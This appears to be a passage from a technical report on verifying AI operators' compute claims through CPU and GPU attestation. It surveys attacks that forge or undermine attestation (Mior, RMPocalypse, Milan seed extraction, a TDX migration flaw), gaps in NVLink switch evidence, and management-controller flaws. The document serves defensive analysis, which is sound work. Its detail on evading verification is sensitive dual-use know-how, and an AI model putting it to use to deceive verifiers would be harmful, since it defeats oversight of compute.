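A joint CPU-GPU claim is that an approved program on the host used a particular GPU. The GPU half usually depends on the host half. In *PAL*M* (2026), a design for proving properties of large models with Intel TDX and an H100, the confidential virtual machine obtains the GPU's attestation result and checks that the GPU has the expected configuration. The design assumes that Intel's CPU and TDX software work correctly. If they don't, the damage depends on what the attacker can do:

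| What the attacker can do | What is left of the joint claim |
|---|---|
| Read the virtual machine's secrets | The approved program ran, but the attacker may have its keys |
| Change its memory or execution | The approved program started, but something else may have run afterwards |
| Forge its attestation report | A genuine GPU loaded approved firmware, and the verifier knows nothing about the host |

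Reading the virtual machine's memory is the mildest of these attacks, but it can lead to the others. The virtual machine holds the session keys that protect its traffic with the GPU, so an attacker who reads them could decrypt that traffic and perhaps send the GPU their own commands. It also holds the private key for its connection to the verifier, which an attacker needs for a relay attack.

### Skyfall and the reading of secrets

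A CPU keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. To save time, AMD's CPUs use a short hash of the data's address to guess which part of the cache holds it, then check the full address. Two addresses can have the same hash. If the hash were the last two digits, for example, the hypervisor's address 7742 would match a virtual machine's address 1042. When the hypervisor reads 7742, the CPU may briefly work with the data from 1042, and the timing of its instructions can reveal that data.

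*SKYFALL*, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google made public in November 2026, uses such collisions to read the saved state of a confidential virtual machine. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team recovered register values and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, the researchers changed the virtual machine's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the CPU's registers. An attacker couldn't do that to a measured kernel without changing its measurement. The team expects that a hypervisor could instead use a known technique for running a virtual machine one instruction at a time. That is plausible, but the researchers did not demonstrate it when they recovered the key.

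### Changing a virtual machine after launch

*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, attacks the part of AMD's Zen CPUs that tracks a program's stack, the memory that holds local variables and return addresses. If the CPU has the wrong stack position, the program may use the wrong values or jump to the wrong place. SecurityWeek notes that the attacker doesn't need to see decrypted memory. The code and its measurement stay the same, as in the hijacking attacks on GPU firmware and kernels.

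*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) reports a joint review by Google and Intel of version 1.5 of the TDX module, the software that isolates the virtual machines. Live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server, and other new features had added 34,862 lines of code to the module. The reviewers found four flaws that leaked the module's own memory and one, CVE-2025-30513, that let the hypervisor take over a virtual machine completely.

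CVE-2025-30513 is another time-of-check to time-of-use gap. While the module imports a migrating virtual machine's settings, the host can change the virtual machine from one that allows migration to one that allows debugging. The host can then read the whole decrypted state and, according to a blog post by Google's researchers that SecurityWeek quotes, build another virtual machine from it. A host can start a migration at any time, so it could wait until the verifier has a valid report. Swidowski and colleagues point out that both ends of a migration can be on one server, so the host may not need a second.

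The review left out the Migration Trust Domain because it wasn't ready. This helper virtual machine checks the other server's evidence before a migration. On November 10, 2026, Intel disclosed a flaw in it that lets an attacker bypass authentication, and rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-44685* (2026) lists no known exploitation. A verifier that doesn't need migration can avoid much of this risk by accepting only virtual machines that don't permit it.

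### RMPocalypse, Mior and forged measurements

AMD's SEV-SNP keeps a Reverse Map Table (RMP) in main memory that records who owns each page of memory. The CPU uses it to stop the hypervisor from writing to a virtual machine's pages. The RMP also protects the memory it is stored in, but only once it has been set up. AMD's security processor therefore fills in the table at start-up while a temporary barrier keeps the CPU's cores away from that memory.

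*RMPocalypse* (2025) showed that the barrier blocked writes on their way into memory but not writes waiting in the CPU's cache. A malicious hypervisor could leave a write in the cache before set-up began and release it once the security processor had finished and lifted the barrier. Writing eight bytes over the entry that protects the table was enough to undermine the rest of the table.

The table normally protects a page of information about each virtual machine, including whether debugging is allowed and its launch measurement. The researchers could read and write the virtual machine's memory by changing the debugging setting, and could make its attestation report describe a different program by changing the launch measurement. The attack worked every time and affected Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, which are all the AMD generations with SEV-SNP. AMD's bulletin of October 13, 2025, summarized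 in Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, describes an attacker with administrator privileges.

Researchers at ETH Zurich have since published four more attacks that mislead the security processor instead of breaking into it:

- *Fabricked* (2026) redirects its writes during start-up, so that part of the table is never filled in.
- BreakFAST, according to XCA, the project that groups the four attacks, tricks it into changing protected settings, which allows forged attestation and debugging.
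- Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *STALEUS*, cause its view of memory to differ from that of the CPU's cores. They could then read and write inside a fully attested virtual machine.
- XCA's *Mior* (2026) sends its reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls.

In Mior, the device was a graphics card. The researchers think the security processor checks the table by reading back what it wrote. The card returned the right values, so start-up finished without errors even though the real table in main memory was incomplete. In one test, the team turned on debugging for a virtual machine that had it disabled, then read and wrote its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another, they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless image. AMD's option to hide ciphertext from the hypervisor didn't prevent either result.

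Mior requires a suitable PCIe device and control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the server's start-up firmware. AMD's threat model already treats the BIOS as untrusted, and AI servers contain many PCIe cards. The team tested one Zen 5 chip, an EPYC 9135. It considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but couldn't test them because it had no such machine with a BIOS it could change.

Intel's protections have had flaws with similar results. In a joint review with Microsoft, Intel reports three that broke TDX's central security guarantee by letting an attacker either forge a virtual machine's attestation data or take over the TDX module.

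A false measurement with a genuine CPU signature undermines a joint claim as much as the forged Intel reports in TEE.fail do.

### The root seed of AMD's Milan chips

Mior gives the security processor false information to sign. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how to steal the secret from which the processor derives its signing key, so the attacker no longer needs the processor. AMD published its response on May 12, 2026.

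On AMD's earlier chips, one fixed key signed the reports of every firmware version, and the version number was only a field in the report. An attacker could install an old, flawed version, steal the key, and then claim to be running any version. For SEV-SNP, AMD made the key depend on the version. Each chip has a secret root seed stored in fuses, and the firmware receives only a hashed form of it. In simplified form, for a version number v from 0 to 255:

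seed for version v = root seed, hashed 255 − v times

Firmware version 4 receives the root seed after 251 hashes, and version 5 receives it after 250. An attacker who takes over version 4 can compute the seeds for versions 0 to 3 by hashing further, but can't compute the seed for version 5 because nobody knows how to run the hash backwards. The full scheme applies this in turn to the security processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the CPU's microcode.

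An attacker with the root seed can compute the seed for every version, including versions that AMD hasn't released yet. The reported version number is then no evidence of what the machine is running, because the attacker can run flawed firmware, or no enclave at all, and still sign as a fully updated machine.

The attack works on EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, and the researchers carried it out on an EPYC 7413. It requires administrator control of the host and the ability to rewrite the firmware in the motherboard's flash memory, which an operator can do through the management controller. It has two stages:

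1. **MilanLaunchy** uses a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 to run the attacker's code on the security processor. If the server has newer firmware, the attacker first puts an old release back.
2. **BadFuse** recovers the seed. AMD had stopped software from reading the relevant fuses but had not properly stopped it from writing to them, and the researchers found two separate ways to exploit this.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first stage a "legacy attack" that is impossible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onward. It lists the EPYC 7003 series, its embedded version, and some Threadripper PRO workstation chips as affected. AMD told the researchers that the second stage, BadFuse, required no action because it depends on MilanLaunchy.

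AMD's answer is reasonable for a server whose owner wants to keep it secure, but it doesn't help a verifier who suspects the owner. The read-only boot code in Milan chips cannot be updated and does not reject old firmware, so an operator could install a release from before the fix, extract the seed, and return to the current release. The server's reports would then look the same as those from a server that had never run the old firmware. Some cloud companies have AMD load a different signing key onto their chips, but the original key protects that key on its way to the chip, so it is vulnerable to the same attack.

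Each chip has its own seed, so a stolen seed can only be used to forge reports that carry that chip's identity. But an operator with only newer servers could buy one secondhand Milan machine and use its seed to forge reports about computers that don't exist. A verifier can prevent this by rejecting Milan chips or by accepting only chips on a list. The list doesn't help if the operator's approved servers are themselves Milan machines.

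The researchers suggest mixing a measurement of the firmware into the key, so that altered firmware would get a different key, and giving the fuses proper write protection. Both are changes for future chips. Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as replacing trust in many parties with trust in one, and the Milan attack is an example of the drawback.

### From disclosure to an enforced update

Most of the other flaws have a remedy, but a patch doesn't protect the verifier until the verifier insists on it. Recovery takes several steps:

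1. The chip maker fixes the code and raises its *security version number*, which appears in attestation reports.
2. The server maker packages the new firmware, and the operator installs it.
3. The CPU signs with a key or certificate that corresponds to the new version.
4. The chip maker publishes data that marks the old version as out of date, and in serious cases may revoke certificates.
5. The verifier raises its reference values and starts rejecting the old version.

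Until the last step, an operator can keep the flawed firmware and still produce reports with valid signatures. Intel calls its process TCB (trusted computing base) recovery. It publishes the new verification data on two schedules, "early" and "standard," which it has set 12 months apart. A verifier gets the standard data unless it requests the early data.

Intel (2026) disclosed CVE-2025-30513 on February 10, 2026. Suppose that Intel had published early data for it that day, and that an operator didn't install the fix:

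| Period | Verifier using early data | Verifier using the default |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 10, 2026 | Machine passes | Machine passes |
| February 10, 2026 to February 9, 2027 | Machine is out of date | Machine passes |
| From February 10, 2027 | Machine is out of date | Machine is out of date |

For a year, a verifier with the default setting would accept a machine with a publicly known flaw that gives the host full control of its virtual machines. The delay gives companies with large fleets time to update, but it is a poor choice for checking an operator that might want to keep the flaw. The early data doesn't help with the months before disclosure either. Google's review ran from April to September 2025, so some people probably knew about the flaw at least four months before the public did.

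Intel also doesn't start a recovery for every flaw. It decides based on severity and other factors, so the verifier should check versions itself. The flaws found in Google's review affect TDX modules up to version 1.5.20 or 2.0.12, depending on the processor, and Intel told the reviewers that it had fixed them all in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14.

On AMD hosts, the verifier can compare the versions in the report with its own minimums. For a 2025 flaw that let attackers load malicious microcode, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* lists minimum versions of 4 for the bootloader, 24 for the SEV firmware and 219 for the microcode. But version numbers don't cover everything. For another flaw, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists a separate bit in the platform information that goes with the fix, and a verifier has to know to check it.

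Raising the minimum too early excludes honest operators who can't yet get the fix. AMD's SEV firmware for Mior is dated August 12, 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the full platform firmware only in December, a month after the attack became public. A verifier that demanded the complete fix in November would have had to reject every affected server. In the meantime, it could treat reports from those servers as weaker evidence and ask for additional evidence.

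Makers can also retire a whole product. After an Intel processor's servicing period ends, Intel stops assessing it for new flaws. From the next recovery onward, machines that use the processor no longer get a positive attestation result.

### Repairable bugs and lost secrets

It would be a mistake to conclude from this list of attacks that host enclaves are useless. Google Cloud had already applied Intel's February 2026 fixes to its servers on the day Intel announced the flaws, and Swidowski and colleagues report no evidence that anyone exploited them against Google's customers. SecurityWeek considers a real-world StackWarp attack unlikely because the attacker would normally need privileged control of the host. For a cloud customer, that is a substantial obstacle. An AI operator running its own servers has that control from the start, so for the verifier the remaining differences matter more:

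| Attack | Needed in addition to control of the hypervisor | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Skyfall | Nothing | Microcode and platform firmware |
| RMPocalypse | Nothing | Firmware |
| Mior | A modified BIOS and a suitable PCIe device | Firmware |
| CVE-2025-30513 | A virtual machine that permits migration | A newer TDX module |
| Milan seed extraction | Old firmware in the server's flash memory | None for a chip whose seed is already stolen |

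Once a machine has the fix for Mior and the verifier requires it, the operator has to find a new flaw. A stolen Milan seed remains useful as long as anyone accepts that chip's reports, because the seed is in fuses and no update can replace it. The theft of the Intel keys that TEE.fail extracts is easier to recover from, since a factory reset gives the server new ones.

Even a repairable bug can have lasting effects if the attacker used it to copy a secret. Suppose an operator reads a virtual machine's private connection key in October and installs the Skyfall fix in December. The update doesn't change the key, so the operator can keep using it to impersonate the virtual machine. After a serious update, the verifier should require new keys generated inside a freshly started virtual machine.

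A stolen root seed also affects old evidence. Whoever holds the seed can put any nonce in a forged report, so an operator who had it could produce a year of "archived" Milan reports in an afternoon. Reports that the verifier received and dated itself are harder to dismiss, but they can be trusted only if they predate the theft, and nothing in them shows when the theft happened.

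## Checking the switches between GPUs and the management controllers

Many large models don't fit on one GPU. At one byte per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up 400 gigabytes, five times the memory of an H100. Operators divide such a model among several GPUs, which exchange partial results as they work.

Suppose one small step of the model is 2 × 3 + 4 × 5. The first GPU computes 6, the second computes 20, and the first adds the two to get 26. If something between them changes the 20 to a 2, the first GPU gets 8. The result is wrong even though both GPUs loaded approved firmware and ran the right program, and both attestation reports are accurate.

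Valid reports also don't show how the GPUs worked together. Eight reports could come from one job spread across eight GPUs, from eight separate jobs, or from a job that also used an undeclared ninth GPU. To tell these apart, a verifier needs evidence about the connections between the GPUs.

### NVLink, its switches and Fabric Manager

Nvidia's GPUs exchange data over NVLink, which is much faster than the PCIe connection to the CPU. In an eight-GPU server, these links connect the GPUs through switches called NVSwitches. According to Nvidia's guide to its Fabric Manager software, updated in September 2026, each H100 has 18 links spread over four switches, and each B200 or B300 has nine links to each of two switches.

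A switch routes data according to tables that software loads into it. On Hopper servers, Fabric Manager sets up these tables. On Blackwell servers, a second program, the NVLink Subnet Manager, configures them. Fabric Manager still handles routing on the GPUs and manages *partitions*, the groups of GPUs that may exchange data over NVLink. When Fabric Manager starts, it reads its options from a text file set by an administrator.

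The guide warns that customers' virtual machines cannot be trusted with the switches, which NVIDIA says "must be controlled by the trusted software." That advice protects a cloud company from its customers. Confidential computing is supposed to do the reverse, so a verifier has to ask who runs the "trusted" software.

### Hopper gives one tenant the whole set

On Hopper, Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode avoids sharing the switches by giving one confidential virtual machine all eight GPUs and all four switches. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that this mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic between GPUs. Gu and colleagues attribute the omission to performance. No other customer has a GPU on the same switches, so the main remaining danger is someone physically tapping or altering the links.

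A reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could compromise this data. It adds that NVLink is proprietary, so decoding equipment may be harder to get than for PCIe. That is a weak long-term defense, as the TEE.fail team showed by observing memory buses with cheap equipment.

Because the switches handle unencrypted data, the verifier needs evidence about them too, and Nvidia provides some. NVIDIA's *Architecture* page describes a tool that checks the whole set in order:

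1. It counts the GPUs and switches and confirms that each is in the right mode.
2. It obtains and checks the GPUs' attestation reports.
3. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for the switches.
4. If the switches pass, it checks the topology, meaning which devices connect to which.
5. It marks the GPUs as ready.

In NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the attestation tool finds eight GPUs and four switches and reports success at every stage. It generates one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches. The user can't configure the policy that decides what passes, which makes the tool stricter than NVIDIA's older one for single GPUs. But an operator who controls the virtual machine could replace the tool, and the tool can load its evidence from a file. An outside verifier should therefore choose the nonces and check the evidence itself, as with a single GPU.

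A pass means the switches are in the right mode, have valid measurements and connect the expected devices. Like a GPU's report, the result contains no information about the data the switches later carry.

Fabric Manager is easier to check in this arrangement than on newer servers. Since the virtual machine receives the switches along with the GPUs, Fabric Manager can run inside it, and the CPU's measurement of the virtual machine can cover both the program and its configuration file. The verifier has to confirm that the measured image includes both. It also can't assume that Fabric Manager runs inside the virtual machine on other servers, since that depends on the GPU generation, according to a reply in the forum thread *After launched the 8 gpu tdx vm, nvswitch raise error*.

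### Blackwell encrypts the links

Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they send each other. Before this was available, Gu and colleagues described how it might work on H100s. Each pair of GPUs would need its own keys, and the sender would place encrypted data in a small unprotected area of its memory for the other GPU to collect. According to the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink that runs at nearly the full speed of the link.

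Support for the feature arrived after the chips. A user in the same thread enabled a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs and found that NVLink didn't appear, and Nvidia's staff replied that support would come in a later release. A user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 series of the driver. A verifier shouldn't assume that a Blackwell server running an older driver encrypts its NVLink traffic.

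NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* states that encryption puts the switches outside the trusted computing base. That is fair for data secrecy, as long as the encryption is sound and only the right GPUs have the keys. It isn't true of every claim a verifier might care about. For example, a claim about which GPUs worked together may still depend on the switches and on whoever configured them.

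The same instructions require the operator to give all of a server's GPUs and switches to one virtual machine, and they do not allow using only some of the GPUs for confidential computing. This limit comes from Nvidia's software for running confidential containers. The hardware can be divided, as Yin and Wang found on a B300 server.

### Two tenants on one B300 server

Yin and Wang, who work at Phala Network, used their company's dstack software to start confidential virtual machines on an eight-GPU B300 server. Fabric Manager offered 15 partition definitions:

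| GPUs in the partition | Number of definitions |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 |

Eight GPUs can form 28 pairs, but only four were on the list, so an operator has to choose from fixed groups. Activating or deactivating a group took 10 to 20 seconds.

In a partition of two GPUs, each GPU could read the other's memory. Data moved between them at 510 gigabytes per second, about 45 times as fast as one program could copy data from the virtual machine to a GPU on the same server. The driver reported that NVLink encryption was on.

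Yin and Wang then ran two such tenants side by side. Each saw exactly its own two GPUs, and neither could see the network devices through which the host manages the switches. In an earlier test, two tenants with four GPUs each started together, and both tenants' GPUs passed attestation.

These tests show that the arrangement works, but they are weak evidence that it is secure. Yin and Wang recorded what each tenant could see in normal operation and don't report trying to break into the other partition. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs on a machine they have since returned. They ran no GPU workload on the four-GPU partitions, and they couldn't test one on all eight GPUs because of a bug in which Fabric Manager kept outdated information.

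With that bug, outdated partition information on the host also caused errors inside the virtual machines. This matters to a verifier because Fabric Manager's record of the partitions can differ from their actual state even when nobody is cheating.

### What a B300 tenant could verify

Yin and Wang list what the tenant could and could not check:

| Item | Could the tenant verify it? |
|---|---|
| Its own confidential virtual machine | Yes, from Intel's signed report |
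| The GPUs' firmware and mode | Yes, from the GPUs' signed reports |
| Whether the GPUs were marked as ready | Yes |
| The health and layout of its NVLink connections | Only as they appeared from inside the virtual machine |
| The Fabric Manager program | No |
| Fabric Manager's configuration | No |
| The routing tables in the switches | No |

The host ran Fabric Manager in this arrangement. Blackwell protects the data on the links better than Hopper does, but it can give the verifier less evidence about the software that controls those links.

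Fabric Manager's records are close to what a verifier of an AI operator would want. Its programming interface returns a list of partitions, with the identifiers of the GPUs in each and whether the partition is active. A trustworthy copy of this list would show how an operator had grouped all eight GPUs, including those in virtual machines the verifier didn't know about. But software on the host produces the list, and the operator controls the host.

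Version numbers are little help. Starting with driver release 620, Nvidia numbers Fabric Manager separately from the driver on servers with the newest switches. A verifier that knows the driver version can no longer infer the Fabric Manager version on those servers, and neither number would show whether someone had modified Fabric Manager.

### Harms that encryption prevents and harms that remain

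If the operator changed a routing table so that data meant for a customer's second GPU went to someone else's, the wrong GPU would receive readable data on Hopper. On Blackwell, it should receive only ciphertext, because it doesn't have the key.

Attempts to alter data on the NVLink connections should also fail. Asad and Grunseid describe the data as encrypted and protected against tampering, but they measured only performance and assumed the security works. They also report that confidential mode blocks multicast, in which a switch copies one GPU's message to several others, so programs that rely on it have to use another method.

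Several problems remain:

- **Denial of service.** The operator can drop the traffic or shut down the links. With NVLink off, Yin and Wang saw the GPUs fall back to a connection that carried about 10 megabytes per second. Sending 10 gigabytes would then take about 17 minutes instead of a fiftieth of a second. Nvidia's threat model excludes denial of service.
- **Traffic patterns.** Whoever controls the switches may be able to see how much data moves and when, even without reading it.
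- **Undeclared topology.** The operator can say that a server holds four separate two-GPU tenants when it has really joined four of the GPUs into one partition. Encryption doesn't expose this, since the GPUs in the undeclared partition have the keys they need.

An operator under suspicion would gain most from hiding that GPUs are working together, since it has no reason to spy on or sabotage its own job. Encrypting the links would help it do so, because an inspector who tapped them could not read what the GPUs were sending.

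Measured virtual machines limit the deception if every GPU in the server belongs to one, because the software inside can report which GPUs it has and which of them it can reach. The verifier needs to account for all eight GPUs, since any GPU missing from the reports could be part of something else.

Changing a partition also leaves some traces. Stopping Fabric Manager loses the state of the NVLink connections, and the administrator then has to reset every GPU on them. If a measured virtual machine kept its GPU sessions open all day, that is some evidence that nobody stopped Fabric Manager and reset the GPUs during that day.

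### Proposed repairs

Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can be attested. In Nvidia's recommended setup for sharing switches, a dedicated "Service VM" already manages them, and customers' virtual machines receive only GPUs. If the Service VM were a confidential virtual machine, the CPU could measure Fabric Manager, the Subnet Manager and their configuration.

The measurement would show which program started and with which settings. It wouldn't directly show the routes in the switches, which could differ from those settings because of a bug or because someone hijacked the program. Yin and Wang also propose signing the routing state, which would show the routes if each switch signed its own tables together with the verifier's nonce. They expect TDISP-style attestation of devices to follow.

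None of these repairs was available on the server they tested. They advise companies that offer multi-GPU confidential computing to disclose that it depends on the host's control of the switches.

### Switches in rack-scale systems

Nvidia's GB200 racks extend NVLink beyond a single server, with the switches in separate trays. According to Nvidia's documentation, an operator can form a partition from any set of nodes (the rack's individual computers). With 18 nodes, there are 262,143 possible partitions, compared with 15 on the B300 server. The switches' control software configures and manages the isolation between partitions, so the verifier depends on that software even more.

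The switch trays do provide evidence about their own firmware. According to NVIDIA's attestation guide, as updated in March 2026, small security chips sign measurements of four parts of a tray:

- the management controller's firmware image
- the configuration of an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reprogrammed
- the start-up firmware of the tray's CPU
- the firmware of the switches

A TPM separately signs measurements of the boot loaders for the switch operating system and some of the start-up settings.

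A measurement is much less useful without a reference value. NVIDIA (2025) lists eight TPM registers for the switch tray and supplies reference values for only two, which cover the core start-up firmware and the secure boot policy. The register for the boot loaders has none. A verifier can record that register's value on the first visit and notice later changes, but it can't tell from the list whether the first value was correct.

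The verifier has to log in to the tray's management controller or its operating system to collect most of these measurements. The controller can block a request, but it can't alter the signed answer without being detected. If the user of the tray's command-line tool doesn't supply a nonce, the controller generates one, so an outside verifier should always send its own. Even a complete set of correct answers doesn't include the routing tables.

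NVIDIA has introduced attestation in its newer NVLink6 switch chip, using the same SPDM protocol as its GPUs. The news report *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* (2026) states that the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and concludes that customers can verify the protection cryptographically instead of relying on contracts with cloud companies. This may be true for the secrecy of their data, but neither encryption nor a measurement of switch firmware establishes which GPUs the operator grouped together.

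### What a management controller can do

The management controller is a small computer that technicians use to run a server remotely, and it keeps working even when the main operating system doesn't. Nertney and Mandakolathur call access to it "extremely powerful" and say the effects could be catastrophic if it fell into the wrong hands.

A technician can use the controller to operate the host and its power supply and to replace the host's start-up firmware. Through a separate set of wires called the System Management Bus, the controller can also list the GPUs, read their temperatures and performance counters, and update their firmware. For this reason, Gu and colleagues' description of Nvidia's threat model includes an attacker with access to the controller.

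Confidential mode removes some of these powers:

| Power | What happens in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Cutting the power or resetting the server | Remains, but a reset destroys the GPU's session keys |
| Installing other GPU firmware | Remains, but the GPU rejects unsigned firmware and reports measurements of what it loaded |
| Changing the GPU's mode | Remains, but takes effect only at the next reset, and the GPU's report shows the mode |
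| Replacing the host's start-up firmware | Remains, so the confidential virtual machine has to withstand it |
| Reading the GPU's temperature and general health | Remains, without details of the customer |
| Reading the GPU's performance counters | Blocked, except in the developer variant |
| Reading a customer's data in the GPU | Blocked |
| Using the GPU's hardware debugging port | Blocked |

The ability to replace the host's firmware is the most serious on this list because some attacks on AMD's enclaves, such as Mior and the extraction of Milan's root seed, require it.

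### Flaws in management controllers

Two sets of flaws disclosed in 2025 show that an intruder may not need the administrator's password and that a controller's check of its own firmware can fail.

In March 2025, the security firm Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, management controller software that several server brands use. An attacker could bypass the login on Redfish, the controller's standard management interface. AMI rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. Eclypsium warned that an attacker could take over the server, tamper with its firmware or trap it in endless restarts. The models it confirmed as vulnerable include HPE's Cray XD670, an eight-GPU AI server. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

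Supermicro's flaws involved the check that a controller makes before installing new firmware. In January 2025, Supermicro fixed one that Nvidia's security researchers had found (CVE-2024-10237). The security firm Binarly then found a way around that fix (CVE-2025-7937) and a similar flaw (CVE-2025-6198), both of which Supermicro disclosed in September.

The firmware image specified which of its parts the controller should check, so an attacker could include a false list that pointed to untouched copies of the original parts. The controller would verify those copies, find the signature correct, and install the altered firmware. According to Binarly, attackers could also use CVE-2025-6198 to bypass the hardware root of trust meant to protect the controller's start-up.

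An attacker needs administrator access to the controller to use the Supermicro flaws. This is a real obstacle to intruders unless the same machine also has a login bypass. An AI operator already has administrator access, so MegaRAC's login bypass gives it nothing new. The Supermicro flaws are more useful to the operator because they let it install its own firmware on a controller that is supposed to accept only the manufacturer's. That firmware could give an inspector a false history of resets and firmware updates, and it could survive a complete reinstallation of the host's operating system.

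### Controlling a server without forging its GPU report

An attacker who controls the management controller still can't sign an attestation report for the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude from Nvidia's patents that only SEC2, a processor inside the GPU, can reach the GPU's identity key, so the controller can't access the key through its wires to the GPU.

Suppose an intruder takes over a controller and installs an old but genuine version of the GPU's firmware. When the verifier later requests a report, the intruder can either block the request, leaving the verifier without an answer, or let it through, and the GPU will sign measurements of the old firmware. The intruder can't make the GPU sign measurements of the current version while the old one is loaded.

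The intruder needs something more to get a false claim past the verifier. If the old firmware has a flaw and the verifier still accepts that version, they might use the flaw to hijack the GPU after start-up. They might replace the host's BIOS and use it to forge the confidential virtual machine's report. Or they might pass the request on to a genuine GPU in another server, which works only if nothing ties the report to the right virtual machine.

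A verifier that learns of a compromised controller can therefore still use the GPU's reports. It should stop relying on the controller's logs, check the host's and GPU's firmware versions against its own minimums, and ask for new evidence after someone restores the controller's firmware from a trusted copy.

### A checklist of components

In the checklist below, *measured* means that hardware signs a hash covering the component. *Reported* means that software supplies the information without such a signature. *Trusted* means that the verifier has no evidence except someone's claim.

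| Component | Status | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | Measured | At start-up only |
| GPU mode | Measured | Read it from the GPU's signed report |
| GPU driver | Measured | Only if the virtual machine's measured image includes it; otherwise its version is merely reported |
| Serving software and model weights | Measured | Only if the virtual machine's chain of measurements covers them |
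| GPU kernels in GPU memory | Trusted | Measuring the files on the host doesn't cover later changes in GPU memory |
| Switches on a Hopper server | Measured | In Protected PCIe mode |
| Switches on the B300 server | Trusted | Encryption protects the data but not availability or the declared grouping |
| Switch firmware in a GB200 rack | Measured | The measurement doesn't include the routing tables |
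| Switch boot loaders in a GB200 rack | Measured | Nvidia's 2025 list has no reference value for them |
| Fabric Manager inside a confidential virtual machine | Measured | Only if the measured image includes the program and its configuration |
| Fabric Manager on the host | Trusted | The same applies to its configuration |
| Routing tables | Trusted | Blackwell's encryption limits what a wrong route can expose |
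| NVLink layout and health | Reported | Hopper's tool adds a topology check |
| Management controller in a GB200 switch tray | Measured | Covers the firmware image, not later hijacking |
| Management controller on other servers | Trusted | Unless the server maker provides signed measurements |
| Record of resets and firmware updates | Reported | The controller that keeps the record may be compromised |

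## Collecting evidence while the computation runs

Boot-time measurements are taken before the computation starts, so a verifier who has only those measurements must trust claims about what GPU memory holds later. Better evidence can come from software inside the machine that records the computation as it runs, or from a verifier outside the machine who recalculates some of the results or measures how much power the GPUs draw.

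| Method | What it shows | What the verifier has to trust | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-flow attestation | The path a program took through its code | The software that records the path | False data that leaves the path unchanged |
| Recomputing a random sample | Whether the operator's records of its work are correct | The hardware that recomputes | Rare false records, and work without records |
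| Cryptographic proof | That an output follows from a given model and input | The mathematics and the checking program | Work for which the operator offers no proof |
| Power measurement | How much energy the GPUs use, and in what rhythm | The meter | Hidden work that resembles declared work |
| Utilization readings | How busy the parts of each GPU are | The GPU and the software that reports the readings | Disguised work and falsified readings |

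### Tracing a program's path

*Control-flow attestation* gives the verifier a record of the route a program took through its code. Engineers divide the program into blocks, each a short run of instructions that execute together, and list which blocks may follow which. Tracing software records every block the program enters, and the verifier checks each move from one block to the next against the list.

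Suppose block A may lead only to B or C, and both lead to D. A run that jumps straight from A to D is invalid, even though both blocks are genuine and a hash of the code would be correct. The method can therefore catch hijacking attacks that periodic memory measurement misses.

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so recording each one separately would produce far too much data. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps. The threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction at the same time, so WarpGuard, the system that Lindenmeier and colleagues built, can cover all 32 with one record. At the start of each block, the warp's lowest-numbered active thread writes a 16-byte record of the block's location, the warp and which threads are active. If 20 threads take one branch and 12 take another, the GPU runs the two sets in turn, and each set writes its own record.

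WarpGuard also links each kernel to the host code that launched it. It inserts a hook before every launch instruction in the host program, and the hook records the CPU thread and the instruction's location. WarpGuard combines this with a hash of the kernel, its launch settings and a counter. The GPU's records from that launch carry the same counter, so the verifier can trace any recorded block back to the launch instruction that started it.

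The researchers tested WarpGuard with an attack that overwrote a kernel's return address, making the kernel run a function that added 10 to a buffer instead of 1. The function belonged to the same program, so its blocks were on the list, but the jump into it was not, and WarpGuard flagged the jump.

The researchers measured the cost on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer whose CPU and GPU share 8 gigabytes of memory:

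| Programs | Slowdown when recording every block | Slowdown when recording only function entries |
|---|---|---|
| SPECaccel, a suite of GPU programs designed for servers | 2.4–128× (mean 39.3×) | 1.2–113× (mean 26.7×) |
| Eight image-processing neural networks | 15.5–120× | 1.9–6.9× |

Programs that launched many short kernels slowed down the most, because WarpGuard has to insert its hooks into each new kernel before the kernel first runs. Hooks that did nothing were almost as slow, so most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools that insert them. Dedicated tracing hardware could therefore greatly reduce it. On CPUs, such hardware keeps the overhead below 5%, but Nvidia's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent. The amount of data is also a problem, as one small benchmark produced 2.52 billion records, or about 40 gigabytes.

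The larger obstacle for a verifier is that WarpGuard's results are reliable only if the operating system, the GPU driver and the CUDA software can be trusted. An AI operator controls all three and could send the verifier an invented path. A confidential virtual machine could in principle measure and protect this software, but Lindenmeier and colleagues did not build that version, and a compromised host enclave would undermine the protection.

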